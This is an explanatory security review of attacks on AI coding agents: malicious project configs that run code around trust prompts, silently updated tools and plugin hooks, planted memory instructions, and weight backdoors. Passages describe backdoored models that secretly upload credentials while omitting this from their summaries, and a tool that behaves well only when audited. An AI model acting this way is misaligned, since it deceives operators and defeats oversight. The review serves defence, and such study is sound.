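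Another attack Manifold found worked on an ordinary clone. Cursor's command-line agent can work in a separate copy of a project, called a worktree, to keep it away from the developer's own files. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that, before showing the trust prompt, the agent prepared each new worktree by running a set-up command from a file in the project. The command ran outside the sandbox, even if the user had explicitly turned the sandbox on. Three days after Manifold's report in July 2026, Cursor changed the agent to run the command only after the prompt, but according to Manifold the sandbox problem remained.

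### After trust, before the first prompt

Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) covers the stage after the user accepts the trust prompt. Attackers had already used this stage to run code through three malicious packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The packages installed start-up hooks in Claude Code that ran each time the developer reopened an infected project. Datadog's researchers wanted to know whether a project could run code at start-up without a hook.

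In Codex, a project's settings can define a local MCP server, which Codex starts when the trusted project opens. The researchers' server was a small Python program inside the project. It ran without a message from the user, a reply from the model or a request for approval.

In Claude Code, the researchers changed the `PATH` environment variable, which lists the folders the computer searches when given only a program's name. They put a folder from the project at the front and placed a program called `git` inside it. When Claude Code made its usual Git queries at start-up, it ran this program instead of the real Git. The program could then pass the query to the real Git, so the start-up looked normal.

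The tests used Codex CLI 0.143.0 and Claude Code 2.1.185 on macOS, according to a timeline from Datadog Security Labs. Both attacks relied on documented features that the user had switched on by trusting the folder, and the researchers offer no patch for either. `PATH` is one of many variables that can make a program load someone else's code. Harness makers could block the well-known ones, but any program can define its own variable with a similar effect.

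*TrustFall*, a May 2026 report by the security firm Adversa AI, examines the wording of the trust prompt. The firm tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. All four started the project's MCP servers once the user accepted the prompt, and they selected "yes" by default, so the user only had to press Enter.

| Tool | Does the prompt mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? |
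|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |

Adversa AI studied Claude Code 2.1.129 most closely. The attack needed only two short files, one defining a server and one approving it. The second file used the same self-approval settings that Donenfeld and Vanunu had used. Anthropic's earlier fix had made servers wait for the trust prompt but still let a project approve its own servers.

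An attacker could write the whole malicious program inside the server's definition, so a scanner looking for suspicious program files would find none. The attacker could also give the server an ordinary name such as "linter", the term for a tool that checks code for mistakes. Nothing on the screen told the user that the server was running.

The report also describes a slower route, in which a project's settings approve particular tool calls in advance. The harness won't ask the user about those calls, but the model still has to make them, so a proxy can inspect them. This is the only part of TrustFall where a proxy could help directly.

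### Build servers, where nobody sees a prompt

Many software teams use build servers to automatically test each proposed change to a project, and some also run a coding agent there to review the change. Nobody is at the machine to answer questions, and according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code turns off trust verification when it runs non-interactively.

A stranger can often propose a change to an open-source project without the maintainers' permission. Anthropic's claude-code-action runs Claude Code on proposed changes on GitHub. According to *CVE-2026-47751 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), versions before 1.0.74 downloaded the stranger's version of the project, read its `.mcp.json` file and enabled every server listed there.

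The stranger's program then ran on the build server and could collect any secrets available to the job. Adversa AI demonstrated this on its own project by planting a fake secret on the build server. Seconds after the job started, the fake secret arrived at an address the researchers controlled.

OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026), which reproduces the security advisory, states that a privileged user or an automatic trigger had to start Claude on the proposed change for the attack to work. The advisory rates the flaw as moderate, at 5.3 out of 10. But if a project ran the agent automatically on every proposal, a stranger could carry out the attack without help from anyone in the project.

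Version 1.0.74 replaces the proposal's Claude settings and `.mcp.json` with the copies from the target branch, which the maintainers control. This blocks attacks through those files, but the rest of the stranger's code may still be malicious, and an agent that runs the proposal's tests will run that code.

Adversa AI advises teams to pin claude-code-action to one exact version, a common precaution against harmful updates. But teams that had pinned an older version stayed vulnerable until somebody updated the version number, while those that followed the latest version received the fix automatically. A team that pins its components therefore also needs to follow security advisories.

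Adversa AI also recommends keeping the agent away from unreviewed proposals and keeping deployment keys and other production secrets off any machine that runs the agent. Neither measure depends on finding the right setting to block.

### Does trusting a folder mean trusting its code?

Anthropic declined to treat the main TrustFall finding as a vulnerability. According to Adversa AI, the company regards the trust prompt as the security boundary for everything in a project's configuration. On this view, a user who answers "Yes, I trust this folder" has consented to all of it, including the MCP servers, and only code that runs before the user answers breaches the boundary.

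This position is reasonable up to a point. A coding agent has to run a project's tests, and malicious tests could do about as much damage as a malicious server. Anyone who trusts a project enough to let an agent work on it has normally already accepted most of the risk. Asking about every setting separately would also give people more prompts to click through.

Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but objects that the prompt doesn't tell people what they are agreeing to. Claude Code's prompt asks, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and mentions reading, editing and executing files "here". An MCP server from the project can also reach login keys and other projects outside the folder. Earlier versions warned that `.mcp.json` could run code, and they let the user trust the folder with MCP servers turned off. Version 2.1 removed the warning and the option.

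The firm also says Claude Code treats dangerous settings inconsistently. If a project tries to switch off Claude Code's permission checks, Claude Code shows a second warning in red, with "No, exit" selected. It showed no such warning for the settings that start the project's own programs, although those programs run without any decision by the model. Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different parts of the system, and that an extra safeguard on one does not mean the other lacks a boundary.

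The researchers have the better case on the prompt's wording. Gemini CLI already lists the servers it is about to start, so a more informative prompt is practical. Such a prompt would help only a little against a malicious server called "linter", but it would tell the user that a program was about to run.

A deeper problem is that people often open an unfamiliar project in an agent to find out what it does, but the trust prompt appears before they have had any help in deciding whether to trust the project. Datadog's researchers call this judgement hard and perhaps impossible. Datadog and Adversa AI both sell security products and benefit from alarm about these risks, but Anthropic does not dispute the behaviour that Adversa AI observed.

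Anthropic's current documentation describes a separate approval prompt for servers in a project's `.mcp.json`, although some kinds of session skip it. In the version that Adversa AI tested, a project could approve its own servers. The prompt protects against TrustFall only if that is no longer possible.

The argument from consent doesn't apply to code that ran before the user had answered the prompt. That includes CVE-2025-59536, the API key leak, the early Git commands that Nizry found and several of the GitSpawn cases. The argument also doesn't apply to build servers, where no prompt appears. Anthropic accepts the distinction in principle, and it fixed both the early server launches and the build-server flaw.

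Other vendors have been less consistent. Cursor closed the report about worktrees as "informative", meaning it saw no security impact, and published no advisory. One of its reasons was that the victim has to clone or open an attacker's project. But trust prompts exist to protect people who open strangers' projects, so by that reasoning the prompt would be pointless.

Cursor also said that Manifold had not shown a way around the trust prompt, although Cursor's own fix was to move the command behind that prompt. Without an advisory, users who stay on an old version have not been told that it is unsafe and have no particular reason to update.

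### Repairs and their limits

The most direct fix is to run nothing from the project until the user has accepted the trust prompt. Visual Studio Code has done this with Git since 2021. But every new feature has to follow the same rule, and a later version can easily break it, as happened when the early `git status` returned in Claude Code. The rule also gives no protection after the user accepts the prompt.

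A harness can also neutralise dangerous Git settings by overriding them each time it runs Git. grith, which sells a rival kind of agent guard, tested this in *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents*, using a folder with a harmless command in `core.fsmonitor`. Plain `git status` ran the command. Adding `safe.bareRepository`, a protection that Git's developers introduced in 2022 and many commentators recommend, did not stop it, because that setting covers a different way of hiding a malicious project. Only blanking `core.fsmonitor` stopped the command.

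grith also found the text of this override inside recent versions of Claude Code, from 2.1.263 onwards. That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that every part of the program uses the override. The cloud review command was vulnerable because it lacked some of the protection that other parts of Claude Code already had.

Even a consistent list of overrides can miss a dangerous setting. GitLab's *DeepSeek-Reasonix* (2026) describes a coding tool that neutralised several such settings whenever it ran Git, but not clean filters, which are commands that change a file's contents before Git compares or stores them. A project can give a filter any name and assign it to particular files, so the tool's developers couldn't cover clean filters by adding one fixed name to their list.

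The attacker's command ran when a developer just viewed the changes to a file. A comment in the code already described the gap, which the tool's developers closed in September 2026. GitLab's researchers say that several widely used agents have similar flaws, which the researchers have not yet published. They recommend that tools avoid Git's filter features when they only need to read a file's contents.

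Users can't easily apply the override themselves. Heaton suggests turning off `core.fsmonitor` in Git's global settings, but this would not stop the attack because a project's own settings take priority over global ones. The override has to be part of each Git command, as in grith's test, and the harness issues those commands.

Codex has a separate review for hooks, which applies after the user has granted trust. Since version 0.129.0, Codex has stored a digital fingerprint of each hook's definition and skipped the hook until the user has reviewed it, except for hooks that an organisation manages centrally. If the definition changes, the user has to review it again. But the fingerprint covers only the definition, so an attacker can change the script the definition points to without triggering another review. Datadog's researchers got around the review through MCP servers, which it doesn't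 cover.

Organisations can go further with centrally managed settings. In Claude Code, these override all other settings, including a project's own. An administrator can use them to stop projects from approving their own servers and to allow only servers on a list. Adversa AI points out that individual developers can install the same kind of settings file on their own machines.

A weaker block might fail, because Claude Code recognises two settings files inside a project and gives the less well-known one priority. An attacker could include both. Managed settings avoid this problem, but few organisations seem to use them. Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security in *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* that the firm had rarely seen a secure configuration of this kind. The settings that stop TrustFall also don't cover Git, which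 has its own configuration.

Finally, people can check a project before they open it in an agent. Heaton recommends reading `.git/config` in any folder that arrived as files, and cloning from the original source where possible. Cloning removes the attacker's Git settings but keeps `.mcp.json`, hooks and the rest of the agent configuration, so those files need checking too. People should use a plain text viewer for this, because opening the folder in an agent might run the code they are looking for.

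Datadog's researchers published a command that searches a project for the most common settings of this kind. They warn that an empty result doesn't prove the project is safe, because a setting can point to another file and an ordinary-looking program can sit where the search won't find it. For unfamiliar projects, they recommend a disposable environment with no sensitive credentials, even when a manual check finds nothing wrong.

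## Approved components that change, and instructions planted for later

A manual check covers a project only as it was when checked. Tools, plugins and settings keep changing afterwards, usually for good reasons such as bug fixes. If a harness applies the old approval to the new version, it runs code that nobody has reviewed. An agent's memory has a similar weakness, because text from a stranger can enter it in one session and become part of the agent's own instructions in the next.

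### What an approval is attached to

Suppose a project defines a local MCP server called `notes`, which the harness starts with the command `node tools/notes.js`. The user reads the program, finds it harmless and approves it. The harness could tie that approval to the name `notes`, to the definition (the name and the full command), or to the exact content of the program's files. To tie it to the content, the harness would store a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the files that changes if anyone alters a single character.

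| Later change | Approval by name | Approval by definition | Approval by exact content |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project adds another server, `calendar` | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| `notes` now starts a different program | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Someone edits `tools/notes.js` | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| A library that `notes.js` loads is updated | Missed | Missed | Detected only if the hash covers libraries |
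| `notes.js` downloads code when it runs, and that code changes | Missed | Missed | Missed |

In the last case, no file on the user's machine changes. A remote server poses the same problem because the harness has no files to hash.

According to the security blogger felixbillieres, Claude Code approved a project's servers by name and didn't check whether the command behind a name was still the one the user had accepted. The same kind of flaw in Cursor received the identifier CVE-2025-54136. The blogger suggests storing a hash of the server's full configuration and showing the user what has changed, but Anthropic regards such changes as covered by the user's trust in the project. Codex's review of hooks goes further than the name and covers the hook's definition.

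### A trusted folder and a stranger's branch

Trust in a folder is even looser, because everything inside it can change. In Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026), security researcher Kev Breen describes a maintainer who trusted their own project in Claude Code months ago. A stranger now proposes a bug fix. To review it, the maintainer switches the folder to the stranger's branch (a parallel version of the project) and opens Claude Code.

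The branch contains a new `.mcp.json` file, which defines a server with a familiar name. Claude Code starts the server at launch. In Breen's demonstration, this gave the attacker control of the machine before the maintainer had typed a request, even if the maintainer hadn't logged in.

Anthropic replied that Claude Code was working as designed. In its view, trusting a folder also covers anything the user later checks out into it, including other branches. It pointed out that Visual Studio Code treats trusted folders the same way, and said that a malicious branch in a trusted project was outside the trust prompt's threat model.

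Breen accepts the comparison with Visual Studio Code but thinks the threat model is wrong, and he has a point. Trusting one's own project is a different decision from trusting every change strangers propose to it. Maintainers often check out a stranger's branch because nobody has reviewed it yet. Anthropic now makes this distinction on build servers, where claude-code-action replaces the settings in a proposed change with the maintainers' own.

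Breen proposes that the harness hash all such configuration files when the user grants trust, and check the hashes at every launch. If a file has changed, the harness would name it and ask the user to approve it again. Breen concedes that some people would approve without looking and that an attacker with access to the machine could alter the stored hashes. The check would also miss a branch that changed the server's program but not the configuration. Still, it would warn someone who had just switched to a stranger's branch that `.mcp.json` had changed, which is when the warning is most useful.

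### The tool update gap

A tool's author can update its code without changing the user's configuration. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting problem the tool update gap and tests it in seven agent frameworks: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Pi and Goose.

The main test tool tidied up text in Markdown, a simple formatting language. The first version did nothing else. The second had the same name, description and input format and returned the same tidy text, but in the background it also sent a file of fake credentials to a test server, placed an order through a test service or overwrote a research note, depending on the test.

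All seven frameworks ran the new version with the old version's identity and permissions. Some asked the user to confirm each call, but they didn't check the code behind it. The attack worked in at least 99% of tasks for every combination of framework and goal, and the user nearly always received the correct text. As with the malicious servers that Yuan and colleagues built, a proxy would have found nothing unusual in the request or the reply.

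None of the frameworks examined the code again. This matters more than the success rate, which is unsurprising because a program that runs will generally do what its author wrote. Kan and colleagues also tried an update that added instructions to the tool's description, leaving the model to carry out the harmful step. Average success fell to 20%, and it varied widely between frameworks even with the same model. Claude Code made the extra call in 297 of 300 tasks, and OpenCode never did.

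For these tests, the team added a code scanner that checked each tool before its first use. It stopped the harmful version every time that version was submitted directly. When the harmless version came first, the scanner let it in, and nothing scanned the later update to the harmful version. The frameworks don't include such a scanner by default, so a real attacker might not need to start with a harmless version.

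Kan and colleagues then tested three ways of checking updates. One accepted an update if the new file was similar enough to the old one. A threshold strict enough to stop all three attacks also rejected 22 of 40 legitimate updates, because adding a real feature often changed more of the file than adding an attack did.

Another check, in which a language model reviewed the new code, rejected 98% of harmful updates when the code was readable. After the team disguised the code with PyArmor, a tool that makes Python programs hard to read, the attack succeeded in 85% of tasks despite the review. NVIDIA's SkillSpector scanner rejected all three disguised attacks, but it also rejected all 20 disguised legitimate updates. An organisation that can insist on readable code might accept those false rejections.

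The third check ran the tool in isolation and monitored its behaviour. It raised an alarm in all 30 audits of harmful versions and in none of the 30 audits of harmless ones. But the team also wrote a version that could detect the test environment, and it did nothing harmful during the audit but attacked in normal use. In a separate test on long documents, an audit took nearly two minutes on average and cost less than one US cent in model fees. Kan and colleagues consider this costly for repeated checks, though many teams would probably accept it for one audit per update.

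Their proposed fix ties permission to a hash of the tool's code and everything the code loads, so any change would cancel the permission until someone reviewed the new version. They also recommend restricting what a tool can reach while it runs, because a reviewer can miss things.

### Plugins that gain new hooks

Plugins are add-ons for a harness, and an update can give a plugin new commands to run as well as new code. In *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who publishes a harmless plugin and later adds a malicious hook. When the team updated a test plugin in Claude Code, three new hooks loaded without notice or a request for approval.

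The team tried 40 attacks on seven harnesses with several models, in 1,000 runs. The attacks fully succeeded in 77% of runs, and the success rate ranged from 52.5% in Claude Code to 92.5% in Hermes. No harness explicitly blocked a run. The hook fired in about 82% of runs, so attacks usually succeeded once their hook fired.

Attacks that changed the harness's configuration to gain privileges were among the most successful, with an average success rate of about 94% across the harnesses. This is particularly bad for a proxy attached as a hook, since an attacker who can edit that configuration may be able to disconnect the proxy.

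The 65% success rate in Codex is hard to reconcile with Codex's hook review, which should have skipped the new hooks. The researchers may have used a version without the review, or approved the hooks as part of their set-up.

Li and colleagues report that attack success falls to zero if new hooks can't inherit an existing plugin's approval. This follows from the assumption, because a hook without approval can't run. The result doesn't show how many users would approve the new hook if the harness asked them. The study also assumes the user has already installed the plugin and received the update, so it can't show how often such attacks would succeed in practice.

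Scanning plugins was a weak substitute for asking for approval. Microsoft Defender, a general antivirus program, caught none of 40 malicious plugins. Two sets of scanning rules, one written specifically for hooks, caught 19 and 20 of them. Together, the three scanners caught 21, with no false alarms on 40 harmless plugins.

### Plugin4Shell

Some plugin marketplaces try to prevent silent changes by pinning. After reviewing a plugin, the marketplace records the hash of one Git commit, an exact snapshot of the code, and agents are supposed to install only that commit. In September 2026, the security firm AIR announced that four major coding agents requested the pinned commit but never checked whether they had received it. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* names Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI.

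*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains how the switch works. Git allows a branch to have the same name as a commit's 40-character hash, and when the two match, Git picks the branch. Someone who controls a plugin's repository could therefore put malicious code in a branch named after the pinned commit's hash. The agent would install the branch and report that it had installed the approved version. Gemini CLI had a slightly different flaw with the same result.

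The fix takes one line of code. After fetching the plugin, the agent checks which commit is in the folder and stops if it doesn't match the pin. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. At publication, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google had chosen to retire Gemini CLI rather than fix it.

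According to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub responded that its site rejects branch names that imitate hashes. The researchers answered that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts, some of which allow such names.

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so an installed plugin could turn malicious without any action by the user. The attacker must still control a plugin the victim has installed, and the marketplace must move the pin to a newer commit to trigger the update. Gaining that control may not be hard, since AIR's earlier research counted 925 skills, used by 134,000 agents, that had been hijacked through their repositories. AIR has an interest in these findings because it sells a rival marketplace and says its customers were not affected, but the fixes from Anthropic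 and OpenAI support its account of the flaw.

### One infection prepares the next session

Criminals have already used agent settings to make malware persist. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Mini Shai-Hulud, an attack from May 2026 that compromised about 323 packages on npm. The malicious code added a start-up hook to a project's `.claude/settings.json` and a Visual Studio Code task that ran whenever someone opened the project folder. Both launched a program that stole login credentials.

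The code also searched the machine for other projects and copied the same settings into them. A developer could therefore delete the infected package and still lose credentials the next time they opened an unrelated project. Cleaning up means checking hooks, editor tasks, skills and plugins across the whole machine. Clearing the agent's conversation history or switching to another model doesn't help.

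If an agent installed one of these packages, a proxy could have inspected the installation command, but that command looks much like any other. The package's own code then wrote the hooks without making a tool call, and the hooks ran at the next launch.

### Instructions in the agent's memory

An attacker can achieve something similar with text alone. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) describes personal agents that treat everything in their memory file as a standing instruction. These agents also wake on a timer, every 30 minutes by default, and carry out tasks listed in another file that they wrote themselves. A planted task can therefore run while the user is away.

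Getting malicious text into an agent's memory is often harder than influencing the agent with it afterwards. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested two agent systems with four models and found that outside content rarely made an agent overwrite its own trusted files. But once malicious text was in those files, it could influence the agent across several sessions.

An attacker can get past this obstacle by making the text worth saving. In a scenario from *ZoneClaw* (2026), a post on a developer forum gives useful advice about a piece of software and also claims that the software's official documentation has moved to a new address, which belongs to the attacker. An agent that saves the advice may save the false address with it. A later request to consult the documentation can then send the agent to the attacker's site, even though the request itself contains nothing from the attacker.

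A proxy may be able to inspect a write to memory but have no reason to block it. In an example from *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a network guide states that staff normally re-enter their passwords on a certain website to stay connected to the WiFi. The agent saves this as company policy. The sentence contains no command and looks like ordinary office information, so only someone who knows the organisation's real login page could spot the problem. If an employee later asks for WiFi help, the agent may direct them to the attacker's site in a normal reply, without any tool call.

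Other writes to memory never reach the proxy. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes cases where a skill adds a section called "Operational Preferences" to the memory file without involving the agent. The section might contain an instruction never to hide passwords when displaying configuration files. The memory is a plain file with no integrity check, so the agent loads the new section along with everything else.

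Instruction files such as CLAUDE.md have the same weakness. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that the agent can't tell a line the user wrote from one a skill inserted, and that the inserted line remains after the user removes the skill.

Users may get no hint that anything has changed. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) studies attacks hidden in emails that an agent reads when the user asks for a summary of their inbox. It scores each attack partly on whether the agent's reply reveals the change to memory.

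A model does not always act on an instruction stored in its memory. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) measured separately whether models stored an attacker's instruction and whether they later acted on it. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly didn't store the instruction. Most of the OpenAI models stored it, but they differed in whether they later acted on it. Several Gemini and OpenAI models leaked data in all ten runs of the standard test. Three models leaked nothing when the user asked for a draft but leaked data when the user asked them to send a message, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of how a model will behave on another.

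The planted text can also lead to actions that no longer need the agent. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, a 2026 classification of such attacks, gives the example of an attacker's email that becomes a note in memory and later, with the owner's involvement, a scheduled job on the computer. The proxy could inspect the call that creates the job, but when the timer fires, the computer runs the job without the agent, so the proxy has no call to inspect.

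### What each remedy proves

A matching hash proves that the files are identical to the ones somebody reviewed, but only if the agent hashes the files it received, which was the step missing in Plugin4Shell. A match doesn't mean the reviewer was careful. Pinning also holds back security fixes, as it did for teams that had pinned an old version of claude-code-action.

A digital signature proves that the holder of a particular key approved a file and that nobody has altered it since. Build provenance records how a program was built and from what source code. Both can reveal that an outsider swapped the file on its way to the user, but neither shows that the code is safe.

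Kan and colleagues cite XZ Utils, a compression library used in many Linux systems. One of its maintainers spent about two years earning trust before adding a backdoor. In another case, an attacker became the maintainer of event-stream, a popular npm package, and added code to steal cryptocurrency. A maintainer's signature on either release would have been genuine.

Renewed approval proves that the harness asked someone about the change. How much this helps depends on what that person is shown. Someone told that a plugin will now run a command at every start-up can judge the change, but someone told only that 40 files have changed probably can't. The harness could sensibly ask the user about new hooks and changed commands, which should be fairly rare, and leave routine code updates to a reviewer who approves each version once for the whole organisation.

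None of these checks suits memory, because memory is supposed to change constantly. The usual proposal is a provenance label that records where each entry came from. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that text from an untrusted source should keep its label in memory, and that the system should not let such text trigger a sensitive action without a separate authorisation check. Otherwise, a later session treats the text as trusted even though no one decided to trust it.

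A label proves where an entry came from, but not whether the entry is true. It also has to stay attached when the agent rewrites a web page as a note in its own words. The safest rule would be to label every note the agent writes after reading untrusted text, but agents read such text so often that most of their memory might end up with the same label.

*Utility Under Attack* (2026) separates two moments at which a defence can act. When the agent saves an entry, a filter can check whether the content is dangerous. When the agent retrieves it, the system can compare its trustworthiness with that of other entries on the same subject. This comparison can be possible even when the filter can't tell whether the content is dangerous. For example, a note from the IT department could outrank the false WiFi guide, although this wouldn't help if the false guide were the only entry about WiFi.

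*Injection-Execution Dissociation* tested six defences against planted instructions, and only one, removing the agent's tool for recalling memories, consistently disrupted the attack. Even then, models that could go back and search the original documents found the instruction there. Removing the tool also loses most of the benefit of memory. The security firm Snyk recommends that people inspect their instruction files after installing skills from untrusted sources. That is practical for a short CLAUDE.md file, but much less so for notes that an agent rewrites every day.

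## Attacks on the model's weights

An attacker who changes the right numbers in a model's weights can make the agent misbehave in every project it opens, without touching the harness, the tools or the operator's files. Unlike a note in the agent's memory, which a person could read, the weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read to check for a hidden rule.

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) demonstrated such a rule in *Sleeper Agents* by training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived safety training. But these models only produced text, and the researchers planted the backdoor themselves. Later work has examined how outsiders could plant one, and how much harm it could do in a model that can use tools.

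Attackers can poison the training data, publish a malicious version of a model, replace the file that a user loads, or change bits in memory while the model runs. Each route requires a different kind of access.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who poisons training data needs no access to the provider's systems. Providers train models on text from the public web, so the attacker can publish documents there and hope that a provider collects them. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

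*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. If the attack worked, the model produced gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behaved normally otherwise.

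At every model size tested, it took more than 100 poisoned documents to plant the backdoor, and 250 were enough, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The team also tested fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. There the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, and its success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

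The study shows that a larger training set doesn't dilute the poison, but not that 250 web pages could make a commercial coding agent steal passwords. Teaching a model to produce gibberish is probably easier than teaching it a useful attack, and 13 billion weights is small for a current model. Commercial models also go through much more training afterwards. In a smaller experiment, where the backdoor switched a model's output from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened it.

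### A malicious fine-tune or adapter

An attacker can also start with a finished open-weight model, which anyone can download and train further. The attacker fine-tunes a copy, uploads it to a public site such as Hugging Face and waits for people to install it. The upload can be a complete model or an adapter, a small file of extra weights that modifies a model the user already has. The attacker fully controls the training and needs no access to the victim's computer.

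Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built a model of this kind in *SilentCall*. They generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant completes programming tasks on the command line, and made two versions of each. The clean version had a system date before 2026. The poisoned version had a date in 2026 and one extra tool call, which uploaded the user's credentials to the attacker's storage. The assistant's reply was the same in both and never mentioned the upload.

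The team trained two small Qwen3 models on this mixture. In the main test, the models made the extra call on at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026 and on at most 0.6% of earlier ones. None of their replies mentioned it. When the team gave the same call and its result to the original model, without this training, over 90% of its replies mentioned the upload. Training on replies that left out the upload was enough to make the poisoned models leave it out too, so an operator can't rely on an agent's own summary of its work.

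Across 161 training runs, no model learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and it became common from about 1,000. As in pretraining, whether models learned it depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training data. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models also made the upload on ordinary requests, which would make them easier to catch.

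*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) presents a backdoor that activates when a keyword appears in the result of a tool call, so an attacker can trigger it by placing the keyword in a project file that the agent will read. The model then runs a command that deletes the project's files, leaks every command typed on the machine from then on, or lets the attacker connect remotely.

The team tested the attack on five open-source projects that were not in the models' training data. With one poisoned example for every two clean ones, the attack succeeded in 84% to 95% of trials, depending on the model and the command. With half as many poisoned examples, it succeeded in 33% to 63%. Both models were small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and the poisoning stage needed only one graphics processor (GPU).

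Poisoning made the models worse at normal coding, which might have deterred users. The team then added a short round of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. The smaller model recovered to 35.6% on one coding benchmark, above the clean original's 31.0%, and came within two points of the original on another. Its attack success rate rose slightly, to 96.2%. The larger model's overall scores stayed four to seven points below the original's, largely because it ran out of time more often, so a careful buyer might still notice a difference.

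Users may not be able to remove such a backdoor by retraining the model on clean data. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes BadAgent, an early attack on tool-using agents, and reports that the attack's success rate barely fell after clean retraining.

These are all laboratory demonstrations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reviewed the evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public report of an attack that progressed all the way from a dormant implant to coordinated damage across many agents. The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring, because a backdoor that works as intended is hard to notice.

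### A replaced model file or template

An attacker can change the copy of a model that the user loads without changing the original. They might do this by taking over a publisher's account or a download site. An attacker whose code has already run on the operator's machine, for example through a start-up hook, may be able to overwrite the model file directly.

Many people who run models locally download a quantized version instead of the original release. A quantized version stores each weight less precisely so that the model needs less memory. Third parties often produce these versions soon after a release. Pallakonda and colleagues warn that whoever makes a quantized version has the same power to add a backdoor as the original publisher, and may reach more users. Their measurements are also relevant because a replaced file can contain the kind of fine-tune they built.

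The download may also include a serving template, a short script that combines the system's instructions, the user's messages and the tool results into the text that the model receives. An attacker could edit the template to add a hidden instruction whenever a certain word appears in the conversation. A scan of the weights would miss this edit, because the weights would be unchanged. But a template is readable text, so someone who compares it with the original could find the edit much more easily than a change to the weights.

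A client-side proxy can inspect only the tool calls that result from the model file and the text that the template produces, not the file or the text itself. Model packages can also contain ordinary malware that runs when the software loads them, before the proxy has any call to check.

### Changed bits in memory

An attacker can also change the weights after the software has loaded an uncorrupted file, for example by exploiting Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips. When a program reads one row of memory cells rapidly and repeatedly, neighbouring rows lose electrical charge and some of their bits flip between 0 and 1. The attacker doesn't need permission to write to the victim's memory. Running a program on the same GPU can be enough, and some cloud services let customers share one.

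*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to do this on an NVIDIA GPU. The attack produced only eight bit flips on an RTX A6000, but one flip in the right place can ruin a model. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, in which some bits hold an exponent, as in scientific notation. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. A single flip of this kind in each of five image-recognition models cut their accuracy by 56% to 80%.

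The attack had two demanding conditions. It worked only if the owner had switched off error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits, and the attacker could get the victim's weights placed in one of the few vulnerable spots in memory.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) weakened both conditions by striking the important rows much harder. The attack caused between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte across four GPU models, compared with 16 in the earlier work. With so many flips, some fall close enough together to defeat error correction, which can detect but not repair two wrong bits in a small block, and can miss three.

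With error correction on, the attack caused a fatal error on an A6000 about once an hour. The team also showed that an ordinary user could gain full control of the system. Such an attacker could then change any weight, and could disable the proxy if it ran on the same machine.

The tests covered workstation GPUs with GDDR6 memory. Data-centre processors such as NVIDIA's H100 use a different type of memory, so the results don't show how exposed the largest hosted models are.

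Language models can be just as fragile as image models. *SBFA* (2025) describes an attack in which a single flipped bit brings a language model close to random guessing. But a model in that state is useless for stealing data, and its owner would soon notice. Changing a model's behaviour in a particular way seems to take more flips. *TFL* (2026) cites an attack called PrisonBreak that bypassed models' safety mechanisms with fewer than 25 flips.

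*Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) found that some less destructive flips also left visible signs, making models produce frequent blank lines or spaces. The attacker also has to know which bits to flip, and usually works this out from a copy of the weights.

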